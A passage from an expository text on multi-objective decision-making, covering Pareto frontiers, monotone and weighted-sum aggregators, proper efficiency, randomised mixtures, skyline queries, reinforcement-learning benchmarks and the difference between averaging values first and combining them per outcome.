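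He proves that an optimal protocol exists for any number of devices and any "reasonable" cost. A cost is reasonable if, for every level s, watching a fixed number of slots is enough to tell whether the cost is below s. The average wait is reasonable. For example, with two devices, if either is still waiting after 20 slots, the average must exceed 10. The wait until the first success and the wait until the last are also reasonable. A cost that depended on whether a device waited an odd or even number of slots would not be, because no fixed number of slots would always be enough to determine it.

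A protocol in this model assigns a probability of transmitting to every history that a device might have observed. There are infinitely many histories, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let J be the greatest lower bound on the expected cost. Wang has to find a protocol that costs exactly J, and his proof runs as follows:

1. Take a series of protocols whose expected costs approach J. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so some part of the series has a first probability that converges. Some part of that part has a second probability that converges, and so on. Picking one protocol from each part in turn gives a series in which every probability converges. Call the limiting protocol L.
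2. Fix a cost level s. Whether the cost is below s depends on a fixed number of slots and therefore on finitely many probabilities. Far along the series these are all close to L's, so the chance of a cost below s is close to L's chance.
3. The expected cost is the integral, over all levels s, of the chance that the cost is at least s. These chances converge at every level, and a standard inequality, Fatou's lemma, then implies that L's expected cost is no higher than J. It can't be lower, so it equals J.

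This theorem concerns a single cost, but the argument extends to several. Suppose another protocol dominates P, and P's expected costs are finite. Among the protocols that cost no more than P in any respect, we can choose a sequence whose total costs approach the greatest lower bound. The limiting protocol also costs no more than P in any respect, and it has the lowest total cost, so no protocol dominates it. Therefore, for reasonable costs, every such P has a Pareto-optimal dominator.

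An existence proof does not describe the optimal protocol. Wang finds it only for two devices:

| Cost to minimise | Chance of transmitting | Expected slots |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the first success | 1/2 in every slot | 2 |
| Average wait | 0.517, then 0.690, then 1 | 2.725 |
| Wait until the last success | 0.529, then 0.786, then 1 | 3.336 |

In the last two protocols, a device moves to the next probability after an idle slot and returns to the first after a collision. No protocol minimises the first, average and last waits all at once. The protocol that minimises the wait until the first success takes 4 slots on average to serve both devices, while the minimum possible is 3.336. With two devices, the average wait is half the first wait plus half the last. Because both weights are positive, the protocol with the lowest average wait is Pareto-optimal for the first and last waits. For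 three or more devices, Wang doesn't know whether the best protocol uses only finitely many different probabilities.

### Why monotonicity alone cannot shorten the list further

Could a designer who knows only that the aggregator is monotone also discard part of the frontier? In a finite set, every Pareto-optimal protocol P ranks first under some strictly monotone aggregator. One that works is

f(Q) = minᵢ [vᵢ(Q) − vᵢ(P)] + ε Σᵢ [vᵢ(Q) − vᵢ(P)],

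where ε is a small positive number. This is the minimum rule with its small added sum, applied to the differences between Q's scores and P's. It is strictly monotone because, when some score rises and none falls, the smallest difference doesn't fall and the sum rises.

f(P) is 0. Any protocol Q with a different vector scores below P on at least one value, since otherwise Q would dominate P, so Q's smallest difference is negative. Even if the sum of Q's differences is positive, a small enough ε keeps f(Q) below 0. With finitely many protocols, one ε can be small enough for all of them, and P then ranks first.

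With ε = 0.01, the four protocols get these numbers:

| Reference protocol P | f(A) | f(B) | f(C) | f(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 0 | −9 | −5.01 | −6.03 |
| B (1, 10) | −9 | 0 | −5.01 | −6.03 |
| C (5, 5) | −3.99 | −3.99 | 0 | −1.02 |
| D (4, 4) | −2.97 | −2.97 | 1.02 | 0 |

A, B and C each win when the formula uses their own scores as the reference. D loses to C even then.

In an infinite set there may be no ε small enough for every rival, but a cruder aggregator works. It starts with any strictly monotone function whose results stay between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the result of each protocol that is at least as good as P on all the values. Only P and its duplicates get this bonus, so they rank first.

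Roijers and colleagues report Perny and Weng's related result that, under the Chebyshev rule with its small added sum, every Pareto-optimal policy ranks first for some choice of weights. They conclude that a designer who knows only that the aggregator is strictly monotone needs to consider the whole frontier, though one protocol is enough where several have the same value vector. The same is true if the designer knows only that the aggregator is weakly monotone, since it might also be strictly monotone.

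The aggregators in these proofs are contrived, since few people would give a large bonus to a protocol that matches P on every value and no bonus to one that narrowly misses. The result therefore limits what monotonicity alone can justify, and a decision-maker who knows more about her own preferences can often discard more protocols.

### Noghin's two axioms

Some decision-makers compare protocols without using numbers. In that setting, the claim that the best choice lies on the frontier is known as the Edgeworth–Pareto principle. Baskov and Noghin (2021) write in *The Edgeworth–Pareto Principle in the Case of a Type-2 Fuzzy Preference Relation* that researchers relied on the principle without proper justification until the start of this century. They call the unjustified version "naive", by analogy with set theory before it had axioms. The need for a justification became pressing once some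 methods began to allow merely satisfactory solutions from outside the frontier.

Noghin (2015), in *Generalized Edgeworth–Pareto Principle*, derives the principle from two axioms about a decision-maker's choices:

- *Pareto axiom.* If P dominates Q, the decision-maker prefers P to Q, meaning that she would choose P and not Q if they were the only two options.
- *Exclusion axiom.* If she prefers P to Q, she does not choose Q from any set that contains P.

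If P dominates Q, the Pareto axiom implies that she prefers P, and the exclusion axiom then implies that she doesn't choose Q from the full set. So any protocol she chooses is Pareto-optimal. This holds even if her preferences aren't transitive, so it covers people whose choices no aggregator could reproduce. But it doesn't guarantee that she chooses anything, since the axioms exclude every protocol in the endless series above.

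Noghin also shows that the principle can fail if either axiom is dropped. Anyone who picks a dominated protocol must violate at least one of the axioms and, he argues, should realise this. The axioms are therefore useful for checking apparent exceptions.

His general version allows weaker forms of dominance. With m values and a number k between 1 and m, it counts P as better than Q only if P is higher on at least k values and equal on the rest. Setting k = 1 gives ordinary dominance. Setting k = m requires P to be higher on every value, which leaves a larger set to choose from, including some dominated protocols. For example, C (5, 5) ties with E (5, 4) on the first value, so E stays in the set when k = 2. Someone who doubts that a gain on one value alone always matters can accept this weaker principle and still discard D, which is below C on both values.

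### Skyline queries

Database researchers arrived at the same theorem. *The Skyline Operator*, by Börzsönyi, Kossmann and Stocker, proposes a database command that returns the "skyline", which is the Pareto frontier of the records in a table. In its example, a traveller to Nassau wants a cheap hotel near the beach. A hotel at $50 and 0.8 miles from the beach dominates one at $100 and 1.0 mile. The database has no information about how much the traveller would pay to be nearer, so it returns every undominated hotel and she chooses among them.

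They justify the command with both halves of the result. The traveller's favourite hotel is in the skyline whatever monotone scoring function she uses, and every hotel in the skyline is the favourite under some monotone function. The first claim needs the qualification about ties, because someone who cares only about price may be equally happy with two $50 hotels at different distances, although one dominates the other. The traveller's favourite must be in the skyline if her function is strictly monotone, or if she has only one favourite.

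If two hotels have the same price and distance, the database normally returns both, but the command also has an option to return just one, chosen arbitrarily. Monotonicity allows this further reduction and no other. It is harmless only if the traveller is indifferent to everything else about the two hotels.

### When a dominated protocol may be the right choice

Noghin warns that the exclusion axiom is "not universal", and the Pareto axiom can also fail if the scores don't represent what the decision-maker wants. In most such cases, the remedy is to correct the scores or the set of options and then repeat the dominance test.

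For some values, more is better only up to an ideal level. Suppose the second score is the number of minutes before a login session expires, and the ideal is 4 because longer sessions leave unattended screens open. C (5, 5) then dominates D (4, 4), even though D meets the ideal and C overshoots it. The usual fix is to replace the second score with the negative of its distance from the ideal. C becomes (5, −1) and D becomes (4, 0), so neither dominates the other. If overshooting is worse than undershooting, the new score can penalise it more heavily.

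If the list of values omits cost, the test can wrongly discard D even though it is cheaper, as in the first section. Adding cost fixes this only if the test is repeated on the original list of protocols, because D is no longer among the survivors. The list may also omit the effort of searching. A designer who already has D may reasonably keep it if finding C would take a year of testing, which is why some methods accept satisfactory solutions off the frontier. If search effort is included as a value, the theorem applies to this choice too.

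**Proxy scores.** Designers often measure a proxy for the value they care about, such as the number of attacks blocked in a test instead of security against real intruders. This does no harm if the proxy ranks the protocols in the same order as the value, because dominance depends only on order. If C blocks more test attacks than D but fewer real ones, discarding D may be a mistake. Coarse categories cause a similar problem. One query in Börzsönyi and colleagues' paper classes every hotel above $50 as expensive. It would discard a $51 hotel 1.0 mile from the beach in favour of a $240 hotel at 0.9 miles, because both fall in the same price class. The designer can fix this with a measure that follows the value more closely or, where none exists, keep protocols that lose only narrowly. Measurement errors call for similar caution, which a later section discusses.

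**Choosing two or more protocols.** The theorem covers only the top-ranked protocol, and the second-best may well be dominated. Both the minimum rule and the product rank C first and D second. A designer who needs the top two but discards D at the start ends up with C and either A or B, instead of C and D. The exclusion axiom is the one that fails here, because the designer prefers C to D but rightly chooses both.

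The designer can fix this in either of two simple ways. She can choose C, remove it, and recompute the frontier, which now contains D. Or, to find the top k protocols under a strictly monotone aggregator, she can discard only those that at least k others dominate, because those others would all rank higher. For the top two, she would keep D, which only C dominates. The same problem can arise in skyline queries, because Börzsönyi and colleagues compute the skyline before cutting the results to the top few, so a good second choice may already have been removed.

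Neither repair is right if the protocols will work together. A website might offer both A and B, so that cautious users can choose the secure login and hurried users the easy one. The pair may then serve users better than C and D would, even though the minimum rule ranks A and B last. Here the options are pairs, so the designer has to score each pair as a whole before testing for dominance.

**A best protocol that may become unavailable.** Suppose C sends its login codes through a phone company that might withdraw the service. If it does, and the designer has already deleted D, only A and B remain, and under the minimum rule both are much worse than D. The fault lies in deleting D too early and not in either of Noghin's axioms, because nothing in the new set dominates D. The designer can avoid this by keeping the full list and repeating the test whenever the set of available protocols changes.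 She should also remove protocols that are already unavailable before looking for dominance. A skyline query can do this for hotels, because the database applies the query's other conditions first, so a fully booked hotel need not eliminate one that still has rooms.

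## Which protocols can a weighted sum select, and which can it never select?

A designer who knows only that her aggregator is monotone has to keep the whole Pareto frontier. If she knows it is a weighted sum, she can sometimes discard more protocols before anyone has chosen the weights. For example, among the protocols A (10, 1), B (1, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4), she can discard C as well as D, because no choice of weights puts C first.

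### Positive and zero weights

A weighted sum with positive weights is strictly monotone, so it always selects a Pareto-optimal protocol, but a sum with a zero weight may not. Suppose a variant of A scores (10, 0). If the second value has zero weight, A and the variant tie for first on 10, and a program that returns a single winner might return the variant. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) point out in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* that a weaker guarantee still holds: no available protocol beats the winner on every value.

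### Why C never wins

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so we can give the first value a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second a weight of 1 − w. A's total is then 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w, and B's is w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w. C scores 5 on both values and D scores 4 on both, so their totals are 5 and 4 for every w.

| Weight w on the first value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
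| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 7.75 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 3.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The totals of A and B always add up to 11, so the larger is always at least 5.5. C's total is always 5, so no weight selects C. Measuring a value in different units has the same effect as changing the weight, so that doesn't get C selected either.

A Pareto-optimal protocol is supported if some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not all zero, ranks it first, and unsupported otherwise. A and B are supported and C is unsupported. On a graph with one value on each axis, protocols with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, which moves outwards as the total rises. For any given weights, the winner is the last protocol the line touches. C lies on the inner side of the segment from A to B, so the line always reaches C before it reaches at least one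 of A and B.

A decision-maker may still want an unsupported protocol. C ranks first under both the minimum and the product. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send her equipment to a place with one mineral, a place with another, or a place with both but less in total. She prefers the third place because it serves clients with different interests, although no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. She can't express that preference by adjusting the weights, so her aggregator must be nonlinear.

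C would need only a small improvement to win. At (5.6, 5.6), it would beat both A and B for any w between about 0.489 and 0.511. A designer who tried only the weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would still never see C come first.

### Convex sets of value vectors

C's trouble is that it sits in a gap between A and B. In a convex set there are no such gaps, since a set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members. If the available value vectors form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal protocol P is supported:

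1. Consider all the vectors that are higher than P's on every value. They form a convex region, and none of them is available, because any protocol with such a vector would dominate P.
2. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, or a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more than two values. The points on this line all have the same weighted total for some list of weights, not all zero. We can choose the signs so that the better region has totals at least as high as the line's and the available set has totals no higher.
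3. No weight is negative. The better region extends without limit in the direction of every value, and a negative weight would make some totals there fall below the line's.
4. P is available, and the better region comes arbitrarily close to it, so P lies on the line itself. No available protocol has a higher total, so P ranks first.

De Weer and colleagues use a milder condition, requiring only that the available set become convex when we add every vector that is worse than some available one. For example, the segment from A to B together with D is not convex, but it becomes convex when we add the region below the segment, which contains D.

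If the condition fails, some protocols may still be supported. A designer can test each one by adding every weighted average of the available vectors to the set and checking whether the protocol is still Pareto-optimal. A protocol that passes ranks first for some nonnegative weights, by a theorem given in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017). A and B pass this test, but C fails because the midpoint of A and B, (5.5, 5.5), dominates it.

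### The ends of a quarter disc

The theorem for convex sets guarantees nonnegative weights but can't guarantee positive ones. Suppose the available vectors are all the pairs (x, y) of nonnegative numbers with x² + y² ≤ 1, which fill a quarter of a disc. The frontier is the arc from (0, 1) to (1, 0), including both ends. Positive weights select the point on the arc in the direction of the weights, so weights of 3 and 4 select (0.6, 0.8). Positive weights can therefore select every point between the ends but neither end.

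Moving from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.995) gains about 20 times as much on the first value as it loses on the second. Moving only to (0.01, 0.99995) gains about 200 times as much as it loses, and smaller moves have even higher ratios. So if the first value has a positive weight, however small, some move raises the weighted sum, and (0, 1) ranks first only if that weight is zero.

Arthur Geoffrion's notion of proper efficiency excludes points like these. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) restates it for values to be minimized. When higher scores are better, a Pareto-optimal protocol P is properly efficient if there is a fixed number M such that, whenever another protocol Q beats P on some value, the gain is at most M times Q's loss to P on some other value. At the ends of the arc, the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit, so no M is large enough.

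Geoffrion proved that positive weights always select a properly efficient protocol. With n values, we can take M to be n − 1 times the largest ratio of one weight to another. Suppose that, compared with the selected protocol P, Q gained more on value i than M times its loss on each value where it does worse. Its weighted gain on i would then be more than n − 1 times its weighted loss on any of those values. There are at most n − 1 of them, so the weighted gain would exceed the weighted losses combined, and Q would have a higher total than P. For the point (0.6, 0.8), M is 4/3.

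The converse holds in convex sets but not in general. For example, C is properly efficient with M = 1.25, since switching to A or B gains 5 points and loses 4, but no weights select it. *Proper efficiency and cone efficiency* (2017) relates Geoffrion's definition to one by Henig, which uses a slightly stricter test than dominance by also counting some very favourable trades as improvements, such as a gain of more than 100 points for a loss of 1. C passes that version of the test. The ends of the arc fail every version, because some trade there is always favourable enough to count as an improvement.

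Positive weights never select the ends, but they can select points as close to the ends as a designer likes. Weights of 0.01 and 1 select a point within about 0.01 of (0, 1). Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved the general result in 1953: in a compact convex set, every Pareto-optimal point is either one that positive weights select or a limit of such points. A designer who uses only positive weights may therefore be unable to select some Pareto-optimal protocols in such a set, but can select others arbitrarily close to them. Later work extends the result to infinitely many values, where it holds only under further conditions. *ABB theorems* (2024) examines its limits there, and *Existence and Density Theorems of Henig Global Proper Efficient Points* (2024) proves a version for Henig's notion of proper efficiency.

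*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves a related result about corners, which are points that are not an average of two others. In the sets it studies, every Pareto-optimal corner is a limit of exposed points, each of which is the only winner under some linear function. This matters for a search that returns one winner per run, because it may never return a point that only ever ties for first.

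If a convex set has flat sides and finitely many corners, positive weights reach the whole frontier. Arrows drawn from a Pareto-optimal point P through every other point in the set, and extended indefinitely, fill a cone. Because the set has finitely many corners, the cone is closed, meaning that it contains every direction it gets arbitrarily close to. No arrow in the cone improves one value without reducing another. The cone therefore stays a fixed distance away from the nonnegative lists of numbers that add up to 1, and a plane fits strictly between the two. The corresponding weights give every arrow in the cone a total of zero or less and every one of those lists a positive total. One of the lists is (1, 0, …, 0), whose total is the first weight, so that weight is positive, and so are the others by the same reasoning. The argument fails at the end of the quarter disc because the arrows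 there get arbitrarily close to the direction (1, 0) without ever including it.

### Mixtures

A designer can often fill the gap between two protocols by choosing between them at random. Let M (unrelated to Geoffrion's number) be the mixture that runs A or B with equal chance. Its average scores are (5.5, 5.5), so it dominates C on average. If the mixture instead runs A with probability p and B otherwise, its average scores are (1 + 9p, 10 − 9p), which dominate C for any p from 4/9 to 5/9.

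The averages of all possible mixtures form a convex set, so once mixtures are available, every Pareto-optimal option is supported. C is no longer Pareto-optimal, and neither is any mixture that sometimes runs C, since running M in its place would be better on both values. But a decision-maker who uses a weighted sum never gains by choosing M, because a mixture's total is an average of its ingredients' totals and can't be higher than the best of them. M ties with A and B when w is 0.5, and otherwise scores below one of them. If the decision-maker instead applies the minimum to the average scores, M gets 5.5, compared with 5 for C and 1 for A and B.

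Mixing A and B makes sense only if they are the nearest supported protocols on either side of C. If the list also included a protocol scoring (7, 7), M would be dominated too, and the useful mixtures would combine that protocol with either A or B.

Each run of M gives either (10, 1) or (1, 10), never the average of (5.5, 5.5). The next section discusses whether the average is the right way to score M. The randomness itself may also be objectionable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a clinic, where tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

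Alternating between two protocols can sometimes replace tossing a coin to choose between them. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982), in which a system repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, always choosing the third action is worth (10, 10). Alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it. Alternation dominates whenever γ is above 0.5. Below that, the second reward is discounted too heavily. A website could likewise use login A on odd days and login B on even days, if its users could tolerate the switching.

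Luo and Pappas prove that randomising closes all the gaps for processes that run indefinitely. Any controller, however complicated and however much it remembers, has a vector of average costs that is a weighted average of the vectors deterministic controllers can reach, and every such weighted average can be reached. Each Pareto-optimal corner also minimises some weighted sum with all weights positive, as the argument about cones implies.

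A controller can also randomise while it runs, instead of tossing a coin once at the start, but the probability of choosing each option can then differ from the share of time spent on it. Suppose two deterministic controllers differ only in what they do in one state. The first returns to that state every 5 steps on average and the second every 2.5 steps. To divide its time equally between them, the system should follow the first on only a third of its visits to the state, because each choice of the first lasts twice as long.

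Sweeping through the weights may reveal little. Luo and Pappas studied a sensor that incurs a constant penalty for each transmission. In one setting, the same corner was best for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so any value tried in that range would have returned the same controller. When they replaced the constant penalty with a curved penalty for frequent transmission, the best controller was a mixture on the edge between two corners, which a weighted sum could at most have tied for first.

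The theorem for convex sets also has a consequence for protocols that face different situations. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) considers a decision-maker who can randomise separately in each situation and scores a plan by its average over all of them. If the plan is Pareto-optimal, a single set of weights makes it best both overall and in almost every situation taken alone. Otherwise the decision-maker could gain by trading between situations. Suppose slightly loosening a login procedure on weekdays gains 3 points of ease and loses 1 of security, while slightly tightening it at weekends gains 1 point of security and loses 2 of ease. If weekdays and weekends count equally, doing both leaves average security unchanged and raises average ease.

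### When a designer needs the full frontier

Roijers and colleagues combine these results in a taxonomy. It depends on whether the aggregator is a weighted sum or merely monotone, whether the designer needs one protocol or a set to choose from later, and whether she may use mixtures. They wrote it for systems that make a series of decisions and score each policy by its average results. In the terms used here, it looks like this:

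| What the designer knows about the aggregator | Mixtures | Aggregator fully known: find one protocol | Details unknown: prepare a set | Set in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum | allowed or not | one deterministic protocol | a winner for every choice of weights | A and B |
| It is monotone | not allowed | one deterministic protocol, which may change over time | the full frontier, with one protocol for each value vector | A, B and C |
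| It is monotone | allowed | one protocol or a mixture | a winner for every choice of weights, to mix as needed | A and B |

The entry for a monotone aggregator with mixtures is surprising because the designer can prepare the same set as for a weighted sum, even though she doesn't know that the aggregator is one. Any protocol outside the set either has the same average scores as some mixture of its members or does worse than one. She can store A and B and work out the right mixture once she knows the aggregator. The full frontier is therefore necessary only when she needs a set, can't assume a weighted sum and may not use mixtures. Roijers and colleagues remark that nobody seems to have made this explicit before, although Pareto-optimality is the most common goal in work on several objectives.

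They use the taxonomy to argue against what they call the axiomatic approach, which takes the frontier as the goal from the start. Their utility-based approach starts from the user. Somebody will eventually pick one protocol and, perhaps without noticing, turn its value vector into a single measure of utility. The right set to compute is the one that contains a best protocol for every aggregator the user might have. Sometimes this set is the frontier, and the approach explains why. When it is smaller, computing the whole frontier wastes effort.

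The argument is convincing when the user has an aggregator and it acts on average scores, but both assumptions can fail. Noghin's axioms imply that people choose from the frontier even when no aggregator reproduces their preferences. Some users may also reject mixtures only after seeing one proposed, when the designer has already discarded C. The frontier is the safer goal when a designer knows little about the user and computing the frontier is feasible. If she already knows that users will apply prices, as with pollution credits, she gains nothing by keeping C.

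### What weighted sums miss in practice

Even where every protocol is supported, trying many weights may give a poor picture of the frontier. Das and Dennis warned in 1997 that evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced solutions. A weighted sum selects the point where the slope of the frontier matches the ratio of the weights. Where the frontier bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many different weights select nearly the same point. Along a nearly straight stretch, a small change in the weights can move the selected point from one end to the other.

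For example, the curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 is flatter than a circle near its ends and bends more sharply in the middle. Five evenly spaced weights on the first value select these points:

| Weight on the first value | Selected point | Distance from the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | – |
| 0.25 | (0.66, 0.95) | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | (0.84, 0.84) | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | (0.95, 0.66) | 0.21 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.66 |

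**Designing structures.** De Weer and colleagues found both clusters and gaps when they compared methods for topology optimisation, which uses a computer to work out where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. Two typical values are low volume, which saves material, and low compliance, which means stiffness. Their simplest example is a truss that can have two, four or eight bars. The trade-off between volume and compliance is convex for each layout alone, but the combined frontier is not, because the best layout changes from eight bars to four and then to two as the volume falls. The frontier jumps at volumes of about 0.07 and 0.055, where one layout can't get lighter because all its bars have reached the minimum thickness. A designer who can choose between several kinds of protocol may face the same problem, even if each kind has a convex frontier.

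They then optimised a beam fixed at one end, divided into 400 by 200 small elements, using 100 evenly spaced weights. The solutions bunched together in some places and left large gaps in others. One gap lay near a volume of 73%, where the design changed from one internal hole to three. Unsupported designs can cause such gaps, but De Weer and colleagues attribute the gaps in this experiment mainly to the optimisation software. It finds local optima, which may not be the best designs overall, and a slight change in the weights can lead it to a completely different layout.

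The comparison included two other methods. The first optimises one value subject to a limit on the other. The second, the Pascoletti–Serafini method, starts from a chosen point and moves in a fixed direction until it finds a design that is at least as good on every value as the point it has reached. It is closely related to the Chebyshev rule and can reach unsupported designs. De Weer and colleagues measured each method's results by hypervolume, which for two values is the area the solutions dominate, bounded by a fixed, poor reference point.

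| Trade-off | Solutions per method | Weighted sum | Limit on one value (two versions) | Pascoletti–Serafini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and compliance | 20 | 0.4629 | 0.4644 and 0.4652 | 0.4681 |
| Compliance and maximum stress | 20 | 0.1428 | 0.1448 and 0.1463 | 0.1474 |

The weighted sum came last in both, but only by about 1% and 3% of the best result. These percentages understate how much the gaps matter to a designer who wants something in the middle. In the stress example, the weighted sum left a large gap where the frontier bends inwards. In another test, of stiffness under a steady load against stiffness under vibration, it had the highest hypervolume, even though most of its solutions clustered around a bend. De Weer and colleagues couldn't say which factor was responsible. They recommend evenly spaced weights for convex frontiers and for a first look, and warn that trying more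 weights won't fill the gaps left by unsupported designs.

**Deep Sea Treasure**, devised by Vamplew and colleagues in 2008, is a standard test in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step, and the more distant treasures are worth more. The test's frontier bends inwards almost everywhere. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran three learning methods on a version for which they list ten Pareto-optimal solutions. Two methods used 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights, one with a weighted sum and the other with the Chebyshev rule. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and tracks many solutions at once. Each run lasted 400,000 steps, and they averaged the results over ten trials.

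| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| All ten solutions | 10 | 801.84 |

Across 11 pairs of weights, the weighted sum found only the nearest treasure, with discounted scores of (1, −1), and the farthest, with (18.61, −8.64). This is because the nearest treasure has the highest weighted sum when the weight on treasure is 0.3 or less, and the farthest has the highest when it is 0.4 or more. A solution in between, such as (13.71, −8.33), is unsupported for the same reason as C. A mixture that heads for the farthest treasure 72% of the time and the nearest one otherwise collects the same 13.71 on average, with a penalty of only 6.51.

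The Chebyshev rule's poor result needs a different explanation, because with suitable weights the rule can rank any Pareto-optimal solution first. Shah and Jeewa noticed that both rules found some solutions during learning and later lost them. Part of the difficulty may be that this kind of learning builds its estimates one step at a time. As Roijers and colleagues explain, that works for a weighted sum, where the total for a journey is the sum of the totals for its steps. It doesn't work for the Chebyshev rule. The experiment therefore tests the learning method as well as the aggregator.

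The weighted sum found only a fifth of the solutions but achieved 97% of the maximum hypervolume. Its hypervolume is so high because Shah and Jeewa set the reference point at no treasure and a penalty of 50, although no listed solution has a penalty above 8.64. With that reference point, the farthest treasure alone accounts for about 770 of the 802 points, so the other nine solutions can add very little.

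Whether finding only two of the ten solutions is a failure depends on the user. Shah and Jeewa aim to find the frontier, because preferences may change and they want as many solutions available as possible. On Roijers and colleagues' approach, the two ends are all that a user with a weighted sum needs. They are also enough for a user with any monotone aggregator, if she accepts mixtures and judges them by their averages. The other eight solutions matter to a user who wants a moderately distant treasure on every trip.

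The weighted sum did better in Shah and Jeewa's other experiment, a maze of four rooms in which the program collects three kinds of objects. With 64 combinations of weights, it reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for the Chebyshev rule. It also found more solutions: 12 compared with 9 according to the table of results, or 14 compared with 11 according to the text. The maze was too large for Pareto Q-learning, and nobody knows its true frontier, so we can't tell how many solutions both rules missed.

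## Should values be averaged before they are combined, or combined in each outcome?

The mixture M runs A (10, 1) or B (1, 10) with equal probability, so its average scores are (5.5, 5.5). These averages dominate D's scores of (4, 4), but every run of M scores only 1 on one of the values. A decision-maker who ranks protocols by their lowest score can use the minimum of M's averages, which is 5.5, or the average of its minimums, which is 1. M beats D by the first calculation and loses to it by the second.

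The same choice arises without a coin toss, because most protocols give different results on different occasions. A login protocol may let one user in after five seconds and lock another out for an hour.

### The two calculations

Let f be the aggregator and X the value vector that a protocol gives on one run.

- Averaging first means applying f to the average of X.
- Combining first means applying f to X in each outcome and averaging the results.

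Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns", where a return is the total reward from one run. C and D give the same scores on every run, so the choice affects only M:

| Aggregator | M, averaging first | M, combining first | C (5, 5) | D (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimum | 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
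| Product | 30.25 | 10 | 25 | 16 |
| Sum of squares | 60.5 | 101 | 50 | 32 |

Averaging first and combining first always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is w₁ times the average of X₁ plus w₂ times the average of X₂. For any other aggregator f, they rank some pair of protocols differently. Averaging first always ties a mixture with a protocol that gives the mixture's average scores for certain. Combining first ties every such pair only if f changes at a constant rate along every straight line between two value vectors, and only weighted sums do that (apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking). Harsanyi's theorem, which the next section covers, derives weighted sums by a related argument.

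For the product of two values, the two results differ by the covariance of the scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together. M's covariance is −20.25, which is negative because each score is high when the other is low. If the scores were independent, the covariance would be zero and the two calculations would agree.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical version of the comparison between M and D. A patient wants a treatment that is effective and comfortable, and judges it by the product of the two scores. One plan gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first plan dominates on average, with (0.5, 0.5), but its product is zero in either outcome. The second plan's product is always 0.2025, so a patient who will have the treatment once should choose the second plan.

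Combining values before averaging doesn't always favour the safer option. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare two lotteries by the sum of squares, which rewards extreme scores. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery scores higher if they average each value first (18 against 12.02), but the second scores higher if they combine the values in each outcome first (19.4 against 19).

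### Why dominance on averages is not enough

The theorem that allows a designer to discard dominated protocols assumes that the aggregator and the dominance test use the same vectors. This assumption fails if the dominance test uses averages but the decision-maker combines the values in each outcome before averaging. Suppose only A, B, D and M are available. M dominates D on average, but D alone ranks first if she takes the minimum of the values in each outcome and then averages, even though her preferences over outcomes are weakly monotone.

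With C on the list, a designer can safely discard D because C beats it on every run. But a designer who looks only at averages will also discard C, because M's averages dominate C's (5, 5). Combining the values within each outcome before averaging makes C the best protocol under both the minimum and the product.

Combining values within each outcome first also removes the advantage of mixing protocols. A mixture's result is then the average of the results for the protocols in it, whatever the aggregator, so it can't exceed the best of them. The shortcut from the last section, storing only A and B and mixing them as needed, therefore works only for decision-makers who average first.

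Unlike ordinary dominance, dominance on averages also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the designer replaces every score with its logarithm, the order of the scores on each value stays the same, but M now averages 1.15 on both values and D scores 1.39. D therefore dominates M on average, although M dominated D before the change.

### Multivariate stochastic dominance

If we know only that the decision-maker combines the values in each outcome before averaging, and that her utility rises with each value, we can test protocols by comparing their chances of reaching each possible standard. With a single value, protocol P passes the test against Q if, for every level t, P is at least as likely as Q to score t or more.

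With several values, a standard is an upper set, which is a set of value vectors that, whenever it contains a vector, also contains every vector at least as good on all the values. With two values, for example, the vectors with at least 4 on both form an upper set, and so do those with at least 10 on at least one. P stochastically dominates Q, in the sense called multivariate first-order stochastic dominance, if for every upper set P is at least as likely as Q to give a vector in the set, and more likely for at least one upper set.

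This test doesn't rank M above D, because D always scores at least 4 on both values and M never does. It doesn't rank D above M either, because M always scores 10 on one of the values and D never does. C still dominates D, because any upper set that contains (4, 4) also contains (5, 5). For protocols that give the same scores on every run, stochastic dominance is just Pareto dominance.

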